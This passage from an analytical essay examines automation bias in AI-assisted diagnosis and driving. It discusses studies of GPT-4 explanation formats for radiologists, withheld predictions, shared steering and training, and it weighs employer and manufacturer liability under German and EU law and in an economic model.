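An explanation should help a user see where the tool went wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI. The rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct, and for the list they refer to the diagnosis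 ranked first.

| What GPT-4 provided | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning accepted right diagnoses more often than those who got no real explanation, but they followed wrong ones about as often.

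Even the comparison with the list is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It got four of the 20 cases wrong in that format, compared with five when it gave a diagnosis alone and seven when it ranked five possible diagnoses. The rates for wrong advice therefore come from a few cases, and the set of cases differs between groups. The step-by-step format had no significant benefit when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. However, this restriction also removed cases in which the format could have helped most, and a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

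The result for the list should worry hospitals more, because a list of possible diagnoses looks like the cautious choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop looking for other diagnoses.

Explanations probably help users catch errors only if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task. If a legal research tool links each quotation to its place in the judgment, a lawyer can check the words in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the case is relevant doesn't make checking easier, and may make a false citation more persuasive. Jovchevski and colleagues report that explanations increased automation bias in some studies.

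### Confidence displays and withheld advice

A tool can also show how likely each output is to be right, which would help a busy professional decide what to check. Such cues helped physicians in the trial of behavioural nudges mentioned earlier. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that lists the lack of such feedback among the conditions that increase automation bias.

A more drastic option is for the tool to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians from hospitals in nine US states made treatment decisions for nine cases, three alone and six with AI. One group saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each inaccurate prediction. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias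 overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there.

Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, despite the message's instruction to decide for themselves. If a missed illness does much more harm than an unnecessary treatment, a hospital could reduce total errors by withholding predictions and still leave its patients worse off. The experiment also tested the method under easier conditions than it would face in practice, because the software withheld predictions that the researchers knew to be inaccurate. A real tool has to rely on its own estimate of its confidence, so it will sometimes withhold good advice and display bad advice.

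Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further designs. "Defeaters" are signals that an output may be unreliable, which require the user to look at other evidence. "Reflection Machines" are programs that question the user, for instance about which other diagnoses would fit an unusual patient. Both are plausible, but the argument for them is mostly philosophical so far. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a Reflection Machine's questions don't suit decisions made in seconds, and that users may learn to answer them by rote. Users would also tend to ignore a defeater that appears too often, as they do with other alerts.

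### Training on failures, and workload limits

In 2021 the automatic throttle on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover from the dive. Htin argues that operators need practice recognising particular failures, such as uneven engine thrust, and that a hospital should be liable if it does not run simulations in which its diagnostic AI goes wrong. US railway regulations already require training on the limits of automatic train control. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* also recommends giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice in simulations.

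The evidence for these recommendations is indirect. Teaching students in Skitka's study about automation errors reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Physicians in Pakistan were still misled by altered advice after a 20-hour course on AI, although nobody knows how they would have done without the course.

After seeing a tool fail, people may still trust it too much, or they may trust it too little. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which everyone followed a robot away from a clearly marked exit during a simulated fire, although it had malfunctioned earlier. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, describes a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had watched a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even after seeing the model outperform the human. Training that shows only failures could therefore teach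 people to reject good advice. Trainers would do better to mix right and wrong outputs and measure how well people tell them apart.

Mayrhofer also describes two cheaper measures tested by Liel and Zalmanson. Their participants chose which of three items was the same length as a fourth, and got about 98% right without advice. When an AI supposedly recommended a wrong answer, they followed it about 27% of the time. They followed it significantly less often when a second AI gave the right answer, and they seemed to do better when told that the work was important, for example for making self-driving cars safer. A second AI may be less useful in practice, because two systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

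The argument for limiting workload also rests on indirect evidence, such as the pathologists whose errors grew under time pressure and the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But the cost is easy to estimate. If a department reads 200 scans a day at 15 seconds each, doubling the time to 30 seconds adds 50 minutes of work a day, or about $167 at $200 an hour. If a missed cancer does $100,000 of harm, preventing one miss every 600 working days would cover that cost. The department would still need to find out whether the extra time prevents that many misses, perhaps by comparing its error rates at the two speeds.

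### Steering shared between driver and car

Some partly automated cars have shared steering, which lets the driver steer gently within the lane without switching the system off. In others, steering by hand interrupts the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford and Nissan owners had shared steering, while General Motors and Tesla owners did not.

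The researchers showed owners videos of a car overtaking a pickup truck and trailer that were touching the lane line, and asked what they would do. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep driving hands-free, and 48% less likely when the truck had been weaving. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would hold the wheel, which suggests that shared steering does not just attract people who always do.

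Most owners believed their car had shared steering, whether or not it did, so they were probably not reasoning from how they thought the system worked. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. That is plausible, but the owners chose their own cars, so Ford and Nissan drivers may differ from Tesla and General Motors drivers in other ways.

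The survey also measured intentions rather than driving. The experiments on deciding first, explanations and withheld advice recorded actual decisions, even though the patients and classrooms were on paper. People's opinions of a tool can be a poor guide to how well they use it. Spitzer's radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. Nearly all of Everett's physicians enjoyed working with the assistant, whichever way they used it. A hospital that chose software by asking staff what they liked might well reject a forcing design that worked.

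Shared steering can help only a driver who has noticed the hazard. BlueCruise has shared steering, but the driver in San Antonio never touched the wheel. The NTSB's recommendations on driver monitoring address the earlier step of getting the driver to look.

### "Possible" and "reasonable" measures

Mayrhofer considers how much of this an employer must do, mainly under German law. There, an employer is liable for harm done by its staff only if the employer was itself at fault, though the law presumes that it was. French law is stricter. A German employer must select, instruct and supervise its staff carefully, and broadly the same applies to its technical devices. It must also coordinate the two, so a hospital with good doctors and good software could still be negligent in how it combines them.

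Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires people to take the precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". It judges what is possible by the state of scientific and technical knowledge, including whether a solution is available in practice. Mayrhofer argues that courts should therefore draw on psychological research. She concludes from this research that an employer can have staff write down their own view first, provide advice from more than one AI system, train staff to question both the AI's judgment and their own, and tell them how well the system performs.

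The law limits how employers can persuade staff to trust a good AI tool. Hiding its past mistakes, inventing explanations or pretending that its advice came from a colleague might work, but Mayrhofer rules these out where the law requires openness about the use of AI, and says that employers are generally not required, or even allowed, to mislead their staff.

To decide which possible measures are reasonable, she starts from the Hand formula:

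- The burden depends on the kind of business. A court may demand more of a wealthy market leader than of a start-up.
- The probability of harm depends on how differently the person and the AI judge a case. If they tend to make the same mistakes, careful human review prevents little.
- The size of the loss depends on the use. A mistranslated drug leaflet is worse than a mistranslated Christmas card.

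The value of careful review depends heavily on how well the reviewer would handle the cases the AI tool gets wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases. If a doctor would get 85% of those cases right, review could prevent errors in up to 4.25% of all cases. If the doctor would get only 20% of them right, review could prevent errors in at most 1% of all cases. A measure to support careful review may therefore be clearly worth its cost in a hospital with the first kind of doctor but a waste of money in one with the second.

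The allowance for smaller businesses is harder to accept, since a mistake hurts a patient at a small clinic just as badly. The law does not excuse a learner driver for lack of skill, and a clinic that cannot afford to supervise a tool properly can usually decline to use it. But the allowance makes sense when the choice is between a modest safeguard and no service.

Written rules will not settle most of these questions. The EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, and Mayrhofer notes that this wording is open to interpretation, for which courts will probably have to draw on knowledge from outside the law. Employers who use such systems will often count as deployers under the Act, and as providers if they develop the systems themselves. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028,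 as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the meantime, ordinary negligence law still applies to an employer who gives its staff an unworkable task.

Injured people may struggle to prove such a claim, because they cannot see how the business organised the work. The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have eased the burden of proof in some cases, but the Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025. Judging by one recital, the directive would not have covered harm caused by a person acting on an AI's advice, on the theory that such harm is easy to trace to that person. Mayrhofer rightly objects that tracing the act was never the main difficulty. A patient can easily show that a doctor prescribed the drug, but will find it much harder to show that the hospital gave the doctor misleading information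 about the software and that better information would have changed the prescription.

### Htin's three pillars

Htin wants to replace the vague duty to oversee AI with more definite duties for the businesses behind it.

Deployers would be negligent if they assigned someone to supervise an AI without designing the work around human abilities. The design might include what Htin calls friction, such as making a judge write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. In high-stakes uses, it would also have to include aids such as signals of uncertainty and maps of the data that most influenced the output. Deployers would also have to train staff on failures.

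The second falls on developers. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Htin points to a Texas law that already protects developers who comply with that framework or a similar one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes a related approach, requiring courts to presume that the AI caused the harm if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how. The developer can then try to disprove this.

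Under the third, deployers and developers would share a duty to keep monitoring the system after release. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and developers would have to fix known faults. Once a failure had appeared there often enough, developers could no longer call it unforeseeable. The database would also supply the error rates that the Hand formula and the checking formula require and that users seldom have.

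The third pillar is the most convincing because it would produce evidence now missing. The first goes further than the research supports. Htin says if a deployer skips the design steps to save money and serious harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". But a cheap precaution is worth taking only if it prevents harm, and the forcing designs in the psychiatric study did not reduce the bias they were meant to reduce. Spitzer's experiment gives similar reason for caution about explanations. A court that treated every missing explanation as negligence would require hospitals to buy a feature that may not help.

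The second pillar could err in the other direction. A carmaker might produce excellent risk-management documents for a driver-monitoring system that counts a look at a phone as a look at the road. Following a standard should count for less if the maker never tested whether ordinary people could do the job it left to them. Deployers could run such a test themselves by occasionally inserting outputs they know to be wrong, recording how many of these errors staff catch, and correcting them before anyone acts on them.

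### Sharing liability without excusing the user

Whether such duties would make users careless depends partly on incentives. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study this question with an economic model in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. In their model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge for it. A user then decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgment. A mistake may injure a third party, and the law divides liability for the injury between the manufacturer and the user.

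If the user knows how accurate the AI is, the best rule is to make her fully liable. She then has every reason to be careful, and she will pay less for a worse product, so the manufacturer also has a reason to make a good one.

The result changes if she thinks the AI is better than it is. In a simplified version of the model, the value that she sees in a check is

α × (1 − q̃) × H

where α is her share of the liability, q̃ (pronounced "q-tilde") is the accuracy she believes the AI has, and H is the harm that the check would prevent if the AI were wrong. Suppose that H is $10,000 and the AI is right 90% of the time. The check is worth $1,000. A fully liable user who believes that the AI is right 95% of the time sees a value of only $500, so she checks too little. If the law then moves half of the liability to the manufacturer, she sees $250 and checks even less.

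So the objection that shared liability lets users off has some force, but Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing can still help overall because it changes what the manufacturer does. A manufacturer can profit from users' misplaced confidence by spending too much or too little on accuracy, depending on what impresses them. Bearing some of the liability can correct this. It can even help by leading the manufacturer to sell a slightly less accurate AI, which users then check more carefully. In other cases sharing makes accuracy worse without that benefit, so the model does not support a general rule that makers should pay more.

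When users overestimate an AI's accuracy, the effect on their effort tends to matter more if the overestimate is large compared with the AI's true error rate. A user who believes a 99% accurate tool is 99.9% accurate is off by less than one percentage point, but expects only a tenth of the errors the tool makes.

The model simplifies by assuming a single manufacturer and a user who buys the tool herself. In a hospital, the employer buys the tool and a doctor uses it. The model also assumes that a court cannot observe the user's effort, which is roughly true of a radiologist's thinking but much less true of a driver whose car records where he looks. Obidzinski and Oytana add that a monopolist has no reason to correct users who overrate its product, which is an argument for requiring makers to publish their error rates.

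Most importantly, the two shares in the model always add up to the whole loss, so each dollar the manufacturer pays reduces the user's share by a dollar. Compensation often works this way when two parties are negligent, but other penalties don't have to. A regulator could fine a carmaker whose monitoring system lets a driver look at a screen for 4.8 of every five seconds, without reducing what the driver owes the injured person.
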